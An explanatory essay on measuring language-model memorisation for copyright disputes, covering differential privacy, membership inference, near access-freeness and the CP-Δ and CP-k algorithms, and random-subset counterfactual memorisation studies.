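# Differential privacy as a counterfactual test for memorisation: comparing a model with and without one book

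## The question and the ideas behind it

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for computations on sensitive data. Four computer scientists introduced it in 2006 for statistical databases. A computation meets the standard if its results have nearly the same probabilities whether or not any one person's record is in the data. A *leave-one-out comparison* removes one item and looks at what changes. The same comparison can be applied to a book and a language model, which is a program trained on a very large collection of documents to predict text. The question is whether the model would give a novel's words such a high probability if the novel had never been in the collection.

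Rights holders have started to raise versions of this question in court. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI's models had memorised its articles. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) observed in *The Files are in the Computer* that the parties, courts and scholars in such cases disagree about what memorisation is, and so talk past one another.

### What an author might be asking

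A novelist who suspects that a company's model depends on her book might mean that the company trained the model on a copy of it. Researchers would then call the book a *member* of the training data, and otherwise a *non-member*. She might instead mean that the model contains her text, so that somebody could extract passages from it. Or she might have seen an output that resembles one of her paragraphs and want to know whether the model would have produced it without training on her book.

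A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Models do not memorise everything in their training data, so failing to extract a passage from a model is no evidence that the passage was absent from training, as Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. A system can also contain text that it never outputs. Cooper and Grimmelmann's (admittedly imperfect) analogy is Google Books, whose database holds complete scans although Google permanently withholds one page in ten from the search display. Resemblance can be accidental. In *Feist*, a 1991 case, the US Supreme Court imagined two poets who did not know of each other and composed identical poems, and it regarded both poems as original. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, used that passage as an epigraph for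 near access-freeness, their proposed copyright standard, which compares a model with one trained without access to the work.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "memorisation". Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) reviewed 120 papers in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* and found no universally accepted definition. Some researchers count only word-for-word reproduction and some accept near matches. Others count a reproduced association, such as a person's name with the right phone number, whatever the wording around it. Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, written for lawyers, a model has memorised a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. They use *extraction* to mean a user deliberately getting such a copy out. They argue that a model that has memorised a work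 in this sense is itself a "copy" of it under US copyright law.

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, reject that step, arguing that memorisation in the technical sense is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. Their example is an encrypted PDF whose key nobody holds, which contains all the information in the original but is arguably not a copy. No measurement on a model will settle this legal dispute, but a measurement can supply a fact that both sides would have to consider. A statistical sense of memorisation works best for that purpose. In this sense, a model has memorised a training text when it gives the text a probability too high for general predictability to explain.

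### How a language model scores a text

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these, one factor for each token:

p(y₁ … yₙ) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

This product is the *likelihood* of the passage under the model. Anyone with access to the token probabilities can compute it for any text, including a novel that the model would never output on its own.

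Multiplying many probabilities together quickly gives a tiny number. Fifty tokens with a probability of one half each give about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. Researchers therefore take the natural logarithm of each probability and add the results. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the average log-probability in *nats per token* (the nat is the unit of a natural logarithm), which allows a fair comparison between passages of different lengths. This average is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means the passage was more predictable. At −1 nat per token, the typical token had a probability of e⁻¹, or 37%, and at −3 the probability was 5%.

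Training adjusts the model to raise the likelihood of the training documents, so the likelihood contains information about which documents the developer used. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) defines a document's *gain* as the difference between its average log-probability under a model trained with it and under a matching model trained without it.

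### Two passages, two models

Suppose the company trained two models in the same way, one on its whole collection and one on the collection without the novel. The second is the *counterfactual model*. Hardly anyone has it, so researchers use stand-ins, called *reference models*. Suppose for now that the novelist has the counterfactual model itself.

She picks two passages from her book. One is a stock phrase, "once upon a time there lived a king", which is eight tokens if each word counts as one. The other is a fifty-token description of a lighthouse keeper's kitchen, whose wording appears nowhere else. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the same pattern as real ones.

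| Passage | Model with the novel | Model without the novel | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, 8 tokens | −0.20 nats per token (probability 0.20) | −0.21 nats per token (probability 0.19) | 0.01 |
| Kitchen paragraph, 50 tokens | −0.50 nats per token (probability 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹) | −3.00 nats per token (probability 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶) | 2.50 |

The paragraph is better evidence of memorisation than the phrase, even though the company's model gives the phrase a one-in-five chance and the paragraph a chance of about one in 72 billion. The phrase is likely under both models because many other books contain it, so the novel added almost nothing to its probability. Training on the novel made the paragraph roughly 10⁵⁴ times more probable. Someone with only the company's model couldn't make this comparison and would wrongly pick the phrase, as they would if they used the per-token scores.

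A high likelihood is therefore not enough to show memorisation without a baseline. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, based their measure of memorisation on the difference between common and rare texts. Removing one copy of a text that many documents share hardly changes the model's predictions on it, whereas its predictions on a rare text can depend on a single document.

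The mistake is easy to make with real models. Earlier researchers had searched for an unusual prompt, shorter than the target sentence, that would make a model output the target, and had counted success as evidence of memorisation. Their example was a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky about missing the shots you don't take. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found such a prompt for Gretzky's line using Llama 2 13B, which Meta released in 2023. They also found one for a sentence of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson spoke during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training data ended. The model may still have memorised Gretzky's line, but this procedure cannot show whether it did.

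Short passages can mislead for the same reason. When the team had the open model OLMo 2 32B complete Wikipedia passages, it reproduced ten-token endings about 24% as often for articles outside its training data as for articles in the training data. So roughly a quarter of what looked like memorisation at that length occurred because the text was predictable.

### From a score to a verdict

A gain is a number, but the novelist wants a yes or no answer. *Membership inference* is the task of deciding from a trained model whether a given text was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the player an item from the training set or a fresh one. The player, who can query the model, has to say which it is. Most players compute a score,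 such as the likelihood or the gain, and answer "member" when it passes a threshold.

Two rates describe how well such a test performs. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of members that it flags, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags. For the novelist, the FPR is the risk of accusing a company that never used her book. A stricter threshold lowers both rates. To summarise performance over all thresholds, researchers often report the *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR. It equals the chance that the test scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

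Carlini and colleagues argue against relying on averages of this sort. They compare two attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses for everyone else, and the other is right 50.05% of the time for any person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first endangers anyone. They also trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures, kept 25,000 others as non-members, and tried the simplest attack, which flags the items that the model fits best. It was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of pictures where it was most confident of membership, it was right 48% of the time, which is worse than chance, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members.

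The same thing happens with text. Banaei and colleagues, who did have a counterfactual model, reached a respectable AUC of 0.767 on single documents but caught only 3.8% of members at an FPR of 1%. If half the documents under test were members, about one in five of the documents flagged at that threshold would be non-members. For a claim about one author's book, the relevant figure is the TPR at a low FPR.

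### Differential privacy as a limit on every test

Differential privacy starts instead with the training procedure and limits how well any test could do on the same two error rates.

The formal definition comes from Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of their 2006 conference paper. Let M be a procedure that uses randomness, and call two datasets D and D′ *neighbours* if they differ by one item. With the later addition of δ, the condition is that for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible results,

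Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For language models, M is the training procedure and its result is a finished model. D could be the company's collection with the novel, D′ the collection without it, and S any set of models, such as all those that score the kitchen paragraph above −1 nat per token. The condition also has to hold with D and D′ swapped. A small ε keeps the two probabilities close together, so that at ε = 0.1 they can differ by a factor of at most 1.105. The other parameter, δ, is a fixed amount added to that limit. *Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006) introduced δ to loosen the strict ratio for events that are not especially likely to begin with. The *privacy unit* must also be chosen, which determines whether "one item" means a token sequence, a document, a book or an author. A guarantee for short sequences does not carry over unchanged to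 a whole novel.

This condition still allows general learning. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues describe a study that finds a link between smoking and lung disease. Anyone who knows that Alice smokes can then infer that she is at high risk, whether or not she took part in the study. Differential privacy permits that inference because it does not depend on her record. The same applies to the stock phrase, which the model learns with or without the novel.

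The limit on tests follows in one step. Let S be the set of models for which the novelist's test answers "member". Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the test's TPR and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is its FPR, and the definition becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, e^ε is about 7.39, so a test with an FPR of 1% can identify at most about 7.4% of true members. This limit holds however clever the test is and however much its user knows about the rest of the data. The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 4 the limit is 54.6%. At ε = 8 this inequality no longer restricts the test, and the swapped version of the condition gives a limit of 99.97%.

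Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved that a procedure satisfies the definition exactly when every test obeys these limits on false alarms and missed detections. They credit an earlier result by Wasserman and Zhou for part of the case δ = 0. Auditors can use these limits to calculate a lower bound on the true ε from a test's performance, as *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) does for software that releases artificial networks. For example, a test that reliably catches 30% of members at a 1% false positive rate shows that ε is at least ln 30, or 3.4, when δ is negligible.

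### Many training runs against one

The novelist's comparison of her two models does not give a value of ε, although it resembles the definition of differential privacy. Differential privacy limits the ratio of two probabilities, one with the item and one without, and her table also contains a ratio of probabilities with and without the novel. For the kitchen paragraph, the logarithm of that ratio is 2.5 × 50 = 125 nats.

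The reason is that these are probabilities of different things. In the definition, chance comes only from randomness in the procedure, which in ordinary training includes the starting weights and the order of the documents. If the company trained its model a thousand times with the novel and a thousand times without it, and recorded each time how likely the finished model was to produce the kitchen paragraph, it would have two sets of numbers. Differential privacy limits how different the two sets may be. The novelist's comparison uses one number from each set, or a single number if she has only the company's released model.

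Neither ε nor the measured change in the novel's likelihood determines the other. A training procedure that ignores its data and sets the weights at random satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0, the strongest guarantee. Yet any two models it produces will assign the paragraph different likelihoods, and half the time the model trained with the novel will assign the higher one. If the developer instead fixes every random choice in advance, the same data always lead to the same weights. If removing the novel then changes even one weight, the two collections are certain to produce different models, and no finite ε covers the pair (unless δ is 1, which guarantees nothing). Yet the likelihood of the novel may barely have changed. Vyas and colleagues make a related point about outputs: a model whose weights encoded its entire training set would violate differential privacy completely, but might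 still never generate anything close to a protected work.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, used this gap to argue against treating such tests as evidence. They imagine a developer who has collected the work and flips a coin to decide whether to drop it before training. The FPR that a judge should care about is the chance, over repeated training runs without the work, that the test still indicates the developer trained on it. Nobody outside the company can estimate that chance for a commercial model, because they don't know the full training set or the exact training procedure, and repeating the training would cost too much.

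Checking the test on other books that the model certainly never trained on is not an adequate substitute for checking it on models trained without the book in question. Suppose a model's loss on a certain text (a score where lower means a better fit) is 0 in half of all training runs that leave the text out and 1 in the other half, while the loss on every other unused text is always 1. A test that classifies a text as training data whenever its loss is below 0.5 will be wrong about this text in half of those runs, but it will appear never to be wrong when checked on the other texts.

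How much this objection weakens the novelist's case depends heavily on the size of the gain. Zhang and colleagues themselves accept a model's word-for-word reproduction of a long passage as evidence, because this would almost never happen if the model hadn't been trained on the passage. A gain of 2.5 nats per token on distinctive prose is at least the same kind of evidence, since variation between training runs would have to be enormous to explain it. The objection is much stronger for a gain of a few hundredths of a nat, because a different random seed might produce as much.

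Even with perfect retraining, somebody would have to decide how many of the documents that mention a book count as part of it. Zhang and colleagues note that publishing a work changes what other people write, so a model can pick up parts of the work from other documents. Suppose the novel's opening line became famous and hundreds of reviews quote it. If the company removes only its copy of the novel, the retrained model still gives the line a high probability and the gain is close to zero, even though the quotations all come from the novel. If the company also removes the reviews, the gain goes up.

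## Near access-freeness: the comparison proposed as a copyright standard

A painter accused of copying can answer that she never saw the original. *Synthetic Data Generators* (Bousquet, Livni and Moran, 2019) considers a painter who probably did see it. A student called Lisa learns to paint by looking at the pictures of her mentor, Mona. Lisa then produces a painting, and Mona calls it a copy of one of hers. Lisa can't deny having looked at Mona's work, but she can try to prove that she might well have painted the same thing if she had never seen that particular picture.

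Bousquet and colleagues read differential privacy as a guarantee of this kind, under which a result that was very unlikely without Mona's picture in the training data stays unlikely with it. They were worried about programs that generate new material, because a program that was asked for new jazz tunes and played back tunes from its training set would score perfectly on the usual measure of success. Vyas and colleagues later turned the idea, which takes up a few paragraphs at the end of a theoretical paper, into their copyright standard, near access-freeness.

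### A safe model for every work

To win a US copyright case, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant had access to the work and that the defendant's work is substantially similar to original elements of it. Vyas and colleagues treat these two requirements separately. For access, they assume that every copyrighted work C in the training data has a *safe* model, written safe_C, trained without C. The obvious choice is the counterfactual model, with every item that contains C left out of training. They also allow other choices, such as a model trained on a small, carefully licensed collection or only on material older than C.

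For similarity, they compare probabilities. Let p be the model under examination, x a prompt and y a possible output. The model is *k-near access-free* if, for every prompt, every protected work C and every output that p can produce,

log₂ [ p(y | x) / safe_C(y | x) ] ≤ k

The largest value of the left-hand side over all outputs is the *max-KL divergence* between the two models. The logarithm has base 2, so k is measured in bits. At k = 0 the two models must be identical. At k = 1 no output can be more than twice as likely under p as under the safe model, and at k = 10 no output can be more than about a thousand times as likely.

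The useful consequence concerns sets of outputs. For any set E,

p(E | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(E | x)

Rearranging the definition gives p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x) for each output y, and summing these inequalities over all the outputs in E proves the result. E can be the set of all outputs that a court would find substantially similar to C. The inequality holds even if nobody lists those outputs or agrees on how to identify them.

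The kitchen paragraph from the novelist's example shows what a given k allows. The model trained without her novel gave those fifty tokens a probability of 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶. If the company's model satisfied the definition with k = 100 bits, it could raise that probability by a factor of about 10³⁰, to only about 10⁻³⁵. The same k would not protect a single ten-token line from the paragraph, because the line's safe probability is around 10⁻¹³ and raising that to certainty takes only 43 bits. This is why Vyas and colleagues leave the acceptable k open and expect it to differ between, say, poems and images.

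The paragraph's total gain in that example was 125 nats, or 180 bits. If we take the novelist's second model as the safe one, the company's model cannot be k-near access-free for any k below 180, so it falls well short of k = 100. A single text can refute a claimed value of k in this way but cannot confirm one, because the definition covers every output to every prompt.

Some prompts make copying likely under any model. If a user pastes C into the prompt and asks for it back, the safe model will also reproduce it, so the bound holds but doesn't prevent the copying. Vyas and colleagues think this is the right outcome, since people don't blame a word processor for what a user pastes into it.

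### Where it parts from differential privacy

The definition of near access-freeness looks like that of differential privacy, with k in place of ε. Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* that differential privacy is stricter. A model trained with differential privacy is also near access-free, with a corresponding k, relative to a model trained by the same procedure without the work, but a near access-free model need not be differentially private.

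Near access-freeness applies to a model's outputs, whatever its weights contain. It compares two finished models, whereas differential privacy compares many training runs, so the novelist's table gives a lower limit on k even though it gave no value of ε.

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a training procedure can be perfectly private and still fail near access-freeness. One example is a procedure that ignores its data and always produces a model that writes the same wholly original sentence. It can fail if the safe models are produced some other way and seldom write that sentence.

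The definition is also one-sided. It stops p from being much more likely than the safe model to write something, but allows p to be much less likely. Vyas and colleagues give an example, shown here with convenient numbers. A model trained on a picture outputs it 1% of the time, and a model that never saw it outputs it 0.01% of the time. A third model that outputs it about 0.0101% of the time is almost exactly as safe as the one that never saw it. A two-sided rule would also require the third model to stay close to the one trained on the picture. No probability is closer than a factor of ten to both, and there is no copyright reason to want the third model to be close to the one trained on the picture.

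### Two models instead of one per work

Taken literally, the leave-one-out version needs a separately trained model for every protected work, which would be too expensive at commercial scale. Vyas and colleagues need only two models. They split the training data in half and train one model on each half, q₁ and q₂. If a work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half was trained without it and can serve as its safe model. A combined model that stays close to both q₁ and q₂ is therefore close to a safe model for every such work.

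Their first algorithm, CP-Δ, builds the combined model by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for every output and rescaling:

p(y | x) = min{ q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x) } / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of those minimums over all outputs, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. (There is a second version that multiplies the two probabilities and takes the square root. It suits a milder form of the definition, which limits the average log-ratio over the model's outputs in place of the largest one.)

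The paper's example shows what taking the minimum does. Suppose one model is trained on each half of the data, with work C₁ in the first half and C₂ in the second. Half the time, each model recites the work it has memorised. Otherwise the two models behave identically, and neither ever produces the work missing from its training data. The table adds an ordinary sentence that both models would write one time in ten when they aren't reciting.

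| Output | q₁ | q₂ | Smaller of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C₂ | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| The ordinary sentence | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Everything else | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

The minimums add up to 0.5, so Z is 0.5. Each original model copies half the time, but the combined model never copies. The combined model's ordinary outputs are twice as likely as under either original model, so k is 1 bit.

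The smaller of the two probabilities is at most q₁(y | x), so p(y | x) is at most q₁(y | x)/Z(x), and the same holds for q₂. The combined model therefore satisfies the definition at prompt x with k = log₂(1/Z(x)). Z(x) equals one minus the *total variation distance* between q₁ and q₂, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. The closer q₁ and q₂ are, the smaller k is and the stronger the guarantee. The loss in quality is also limited, because the combined model is no further from q₁ or q₂ than they are from each other, although each of them was trained on only half the data.

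All this depends on each work appearing in only one half of the data. If up to m items contain the work, Vyas and colleagues split the data into m + 1 parts, so that at least one part must be free of it. For a novel whose opening line appears in hundreds of reviews, that would mean training hundreds of models, each on a small fraction of the data. They suggest removing duplicates first, or grouping documents by content or author so that related ones land in the same part, and they accept that this will be approximate.

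### Checking each output

CP-Δ is hard to run on whole passages because Z is a sum over every possible output. The second algorithm, CP-k, avoids this sum. It starts from any model p, which may have been trained on all the data. It draws an output y from p, computes log₂ [p(y | x)/q(y | x)] for each safe model q, and releases y only if every value is at most k. Otherwise it discards y and draws again.

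This is the novelist's comparison, except that the company runs it on each output before anyone sees it. With a threshold of 50 bits, the kitchen paragraph would fail, with a gain of 180 bits. The phrase "once upon a time there lived a king" would pass, because its gain over all eight tokens was about a tenth of a bit.

The guarantee is weaker than the threshold k because discarding some outputs makes the remaining ones more likely. If a share ν of draws passes the check, each surviving output becomes 1/ν times as likely, so the guarantee at that prompt is k + log₂(1/ν). This adds one bit when half the draws pass. When hardly any pass, the guarantee becomes weak and the system also spends a long time redrawing.

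### How large k turns out to be

Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on an image generator. To a standard set of 50,000 small photographs, they added many copies of two other images as stand-ins for copyrighted works, enough to make up about 2% of the data. A model trained on all the data reproduced both images, and two models, each trained on a different half of the data, reproduced one each. With CP-k at a threshold of 500 bits, none of 2,000 generated images was a copy, and the check discarded only 3.5% of draws. The log-ratios fell into two well-separated groups, and the higher group contained all the copies and nothing else.

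The formal guarantee in that experiment was a little over 500 bits. That would be far too weak for privacy, where a guarantee is already close to useless at ε = 8. It may still be meaningful for copyright, because there the bound is compared with the amount of information in the work. Vyas and colleagues estimate that one of these images contains roughly 7,680 bits, which puts the chance of an exact copy below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. They note that this covers only exact copies. A near copy would be more likely under the safe model, and no one has worked out by how much. The clean gap between the two groups is better evidence than the bound that the method worked here.

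For text, they trained pairs of language models on separate parts of a web collection and combined each pair with CP-Δ, one token at a time. The combined models predicted text slightly better than the originals, probably because averaging two models tends to help. The average k for a single token was about 7% of the token's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the token is, with models of 350 million parameters, and 13% with models of 125 million. If k stayed at these averages for every token, the chance of copying a passage would shrink exponentially with its length. But the averages are taken over random points in the training text, most of which no model has memorised. In the middle of a paragraph that one model has memorised, that model gives the next token a probability close to 1 while the other spreads its probability over many tokens, so k there would be far above the average.

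Chen and colleagues tested memorisation by repeating 600 training samples 40 times each, prompting the models with the first ten tokens of each sample, and measuring how far the continuations were from the originals. Combining two models, each trained on half the data, token by token moved the outputs well away from the memorised text.

They also estimated k for whole sentences. For a single token, a computer can list every option and calculate k exactly, but T tokens from a vocabulary of K have K^T possible outputs, which is too many to list. So they drew samples from the combined model, averaged the log-ratio against each safe model, and took the larger average. This estimates the weaker, average form of k and does not bound the worst case. For a sentence of twenty tokens, 100 to 1,000 samples are enough.

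Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, further on medical abstracts and found that k grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text. On a small next-word predictor for Stack Overflow posts, lowering the threshold in CP-k did not reliably lower k. With the threshold at 1, most measured values of k were still above 1, because a stricter threshold rejects more draws, which increases the log₂(1/ν) term. The disagreement between the two safe models limits how low k can go, and Chen and colleagues could reduce it further only by making the output more random.

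A fixed allowance per token is a problem for protecting a book, because it adds up to a large allowance over a chapter. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) instead sets a single budget for the whole sequence, relative to a safe model trained only on permissively licensed text.

The choice of safe model is itself a weak point. In a lawsuit, the defendant would presumably have to supply the model. Chen and colleagues observe that a defendant could choose a different one for each prompt and each work, and that a richer company could train better safe models and so report a smaller k for the same product. A claimant would struggle to dispute the figure unless she could train her own models.

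### Objections from copyright law

Livni and Moran, two of the three people who wrote the story of Lisa and Mona, later joined two legal scholars to argue against using its comparison as a legal test. In their paper (Elkin-Koren et al.), the four argue that such comparisons are too strict in some cases and too lenient in others.

Tests like near access-freeness are too strict as copyright standards because copyright protects an author's expression, not ideas or facts. When Universal made a film about a quarrel between a Jewish and an Irish father whose children marry, a court let it borrow that outline from Anne Nichols's play *Abie's Irish Rose*. Another court let CBS draw heavily on Jay Robert Nash's theories about the gangster John Dillinger. If such a theory appears in only one book, a model trained without that book would be unlikely to produce it, so a low k would suppress the theory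 along with the author's wording. A low k would also suppress parody, which US law often permits as fair use even when it takes a good deal of the original.

Near access-freeness comparisons are too lenient because a model can learn protected expression from other works that contain it. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the singer Prince, and Andy Warhol made a series of portraits from the photograph. A model trained on Warhol's portraits but never on the photograph could still reproduce what was original in Goldsmith's picture. A safe model that had also seen the portraits would do the same, so the ratio would stay small and the test would not detect the copying.

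Elkin-Koren and colleagues show why it is difficult to make the standard less strict by letting safe_C learn from C only what the law allows, such as how to parody it. The combined model must also stay close to the safe models for all the other works. If one of those has learned nothing from C, it will give the parody a very low probability, so the combined model must too. The change therefore helps only if every safe model learns from C in this way.

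Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, accepts most of these points but calls the target a "straw man", since nobody is proposing to replace copyright law with an inequality. Cohen argues that a condition meant to guarantee safety can be useful even if it is too strict, but fails if it is too lenient. That seems right, and it makes Warhol's portraits a more serious problem than Dillinger. The strictness also depends partly on the size of the budget. Some tens of bits leave room for the gist of an idea but not for a page of someone's prose, although the calculation doesn't show which of the two used up the bits.

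Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, raise a simpler legal objection to the core of Lisa's argument. They argue that under copyright law, someone who copied from the plaintiff is not excused just because she would otherwise have copied the same thing from somebody else. They borrow an illustration from Judge Learned Hand. If a man who had never come across Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" somehow composed it afresh, he would own a copyright in his version. Other people could still copy Keats's poem but not his, and someone who copied his could not defend herself by pointing out that Keats's was just as easy to find.

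Cohen agrees that the defence fails. If the work was in the training data, the developer had access to it, and no statement about some other model changes that. *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety* (2024) repeats the objection but keeps the inequality as a statement about risk, namely that access can raise the chance of a substantially similar output by only a limited factor. Near access-freeness may then make a lawsuit less likely without being much help to a developer who has been sued. Evidence of real independence would help. Lee and colleagues recall that the Bee Gees, when accused of copying a song, produced a work tape of themselves writing theirs. A developer could similarly try to show that neither the work nor anything derived from it was in the data, which is hard with a large web collection.

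None of this counts against a claimant who uses the comparison to show copying. Lee and colleagues explain that it can be hard to tell whether an output resembles a work because of copying or by coincidence, and that often the only evidence is access and the similarity itself. If the output is 10⁵⁴ times more likely under the company's model than under a matched model without the book, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. A court would still have to decide whether the copying was substantial and whether the law allowed it.

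### Verbatim copies from compliant models

Cohen also proved, with two constructions, that the guarantee is weaker than it looks. The first builds on an observation by Thomas Steinke and defeats CP-Δ. Its training procedure makes an ordinary model and adds a lookup table from the ideas of each training work to that work's full text. If a prompt matches the ideas of a stored work, the model outputs that work. Otherwise it behaves normally.

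Suppose CP-Δ runs on top of this, and a user asks for the kitchen paragraph by describing its content without using any of its wording. The model whose half contains the novel gives the paragraph probability 1 and every other output probability 0. The other model has no matching entry, so it answers normally and gives the paragraph its usual probability of 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶. The smaller of the two probabilities is therefore zero for everything except the paragraph. Rescaling turns 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶ into 1, so the combined model outputs the paragraph every time.

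The theorem still holds, but its guarantee at this prompt is log₂(1/Z), or 216 bits. Since 2²¹⁶ × 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶ is about 1, the bound rules nothing out. The two-spike example worked because the models matched on everything except the memorised works, whereas here they share only the memorised work. With CP-k in place of CP-Δ, the system sometimes never finds an output it is allowed to release.

A developer could respond by fixing one value of k for all prompts and refusing to answer when the system can't meet it. The second construction covers that case. The whole training set is written as a string of zeros and ones, and the safe model is a fair coin, which contains nobody's work. The model being tested is a slightly biased coin. Given a position in the string, it returns the correct digit a little more than half the time. For k = 0.1 it can be right 53.6% of the time, because 0.536/0.5 is 2^0.1.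 A single answer reveals almost nothing, but after about a thousand answers to the same question, the majority is correct with a probability of 99%. A user can repeat this for every position and recover the entire training set. Cohen proves that this works for any k above zero, with more questions needed as k shrinks.

Nobody would train either of these models on purpose, and Cohen allows that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many ordinary settings. The proofs matter because the definition was supposed to rule such models out by itself. The failure over many questions also occurs outside contrived cases. *VA3* (Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, 2023) showed with image generators that repeated requests raise the chance of an infringing output even when a bound applies to each output separately. Authors made a similar complaint about Google's book search, saying that users could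 piece together whole passages from snippets. According to Elkin-Koren and colleagues, the court rejected the claim only because Google had limited the number of snippets and blocked certain pages.

Differential privacy applied to the weights does not weaken like this, because every answer is computed from the same protected weights, so a thousand answers reveal no more about the training data than the weights do. Cohen proves that such training does protect careful users from copying by accident, provided no copyrighted work feeds into more than one item of the training data.

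## Hundreds of small models trained on random subsets

The novelist's gain came from a single pair of models, so part of it could be due to chance differences between the two training runs. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2021 work on common and rare texts, judged such a pair too noisy to show the effect of one document, so they trained hundreds of models and compared averages. This is practical only with small models, but it lets researchers run the leave-one-out comparison properly and find out how much it can detect.

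### Two averages in place of two models

Let D be a collection of documents, S a random subset of it, and A(S) the model that a training procedure A produces from S. Let M(A(S), x) be a score for how well that model predicts a text x. The *counterfactual memorisation* of x is

mem(x) = E[ M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S ] − E[ M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S ]

E is the average over the random choice of S and the randomness of training. The first term is the average score of models trained with x, and the second is the average score of those trained without it.

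This difference between two averages is closer to differential privacy than the novelist's single gain was because, like differential privacy, it concerns what happens over many training runs. It is a much weaker statement, though, because the averages can agree even if results vary far more across the runs with x than across the runs without it.

Zhang and colleagues used accuracy for M, measured as the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is correct, given the true preceding tokens. A score of 0.4 therefore means that training on the text raised accuracy on it by 40 percentage points. Accuracy is a coarser measure than log-probability. If training on the novel raises a word's probability from 1% to 30% but another word is still more likely, accuracy does not change.

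Zhang and colleagues took the formula from Vitaly Feldman, who proposed it in 2020 for classifiers, models that assign labels to items. In his version, the score is the chance that the classifier gives a training item its recorded label. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang estimated the formula's value for image classifiers the same year. Carlini and colleagues concluded from this work that a few unusual items affect the trained model far more than typical ones do, and that some memorisation may be necessary for the best possible accuracy on new items.

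### How one set of models serves every text

The random-subset estimator avoids training a new model for every document. Zhang and colleagues trained each model on a random subset of the same size, so every model serves as a "with" model for the documents in its subset and a "without" model for all the others. The invented scores below illustrate this with four models and two texts.

| Model | Trained on the novel? | Trained on a cookbook? | Score on the novel | Score on the cookbook |
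|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 2 | yes | yes | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 3 | no | yes | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 4 | no | no | 0.31 | 0.40 |

The novel averages 0.78 in models 1 and 2 and 0.32 in models 3 and 4, so its counterfactual memorisation is 0.46. The cookbook averages 0.49 in models 2 and 3 and 0.41 in models 1 and 4, so its counterfactual memorisation is 0.08. The same four runs produced both figures and would produce one for each of a million other texts.

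Zhang and colleagues took about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections: news articles (RealNews), web pages (C4) and English Wikipedia. For each collection, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents. A given document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. Leaving out one document at a time would have required at least one model per document, or more than two million per collection.

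To check whether 400 models were enough, the researchers split them into separate groups and compared how each group ranked the documents. The rankings varied a lot between small groups but agreed almost perfectly between groups of 96 models.

The drawback of this method is that each "without" model lacks about three-quarters of the other documents as well as x, so none of them is the model the company would have produced by dropping one book. The difference matters most for texts with copies elsewhere in the collection. If a text has one other copy, a quarter of the "without" models will have trained on that copy. With ten other copies, about 94% will have trained on at least one.

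### Which texts scored high

Odd-looking text scored highest. In the news collection, an old press release in all capitals scored 0.65, and a soup recipe and a page mixing English with Arabic both scored about 0.58. Reports of particular events scored lower, such as one about a Texas school that withdrew a student's suspension, at 0.28. Two articles about share options in different companies, which followed the same template almost word for word, scored near the bottom at 0.04.

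Like the novelist's stock phrase, the template articles score low because the collection contains many other texts like them. Texts that are too hard also score low, because even the models trained on them predict them badly. Scores were highest for texts of medium difficulty. A low score could therefore mean either that a text was predictable without training on it or that the models failed to learn it.

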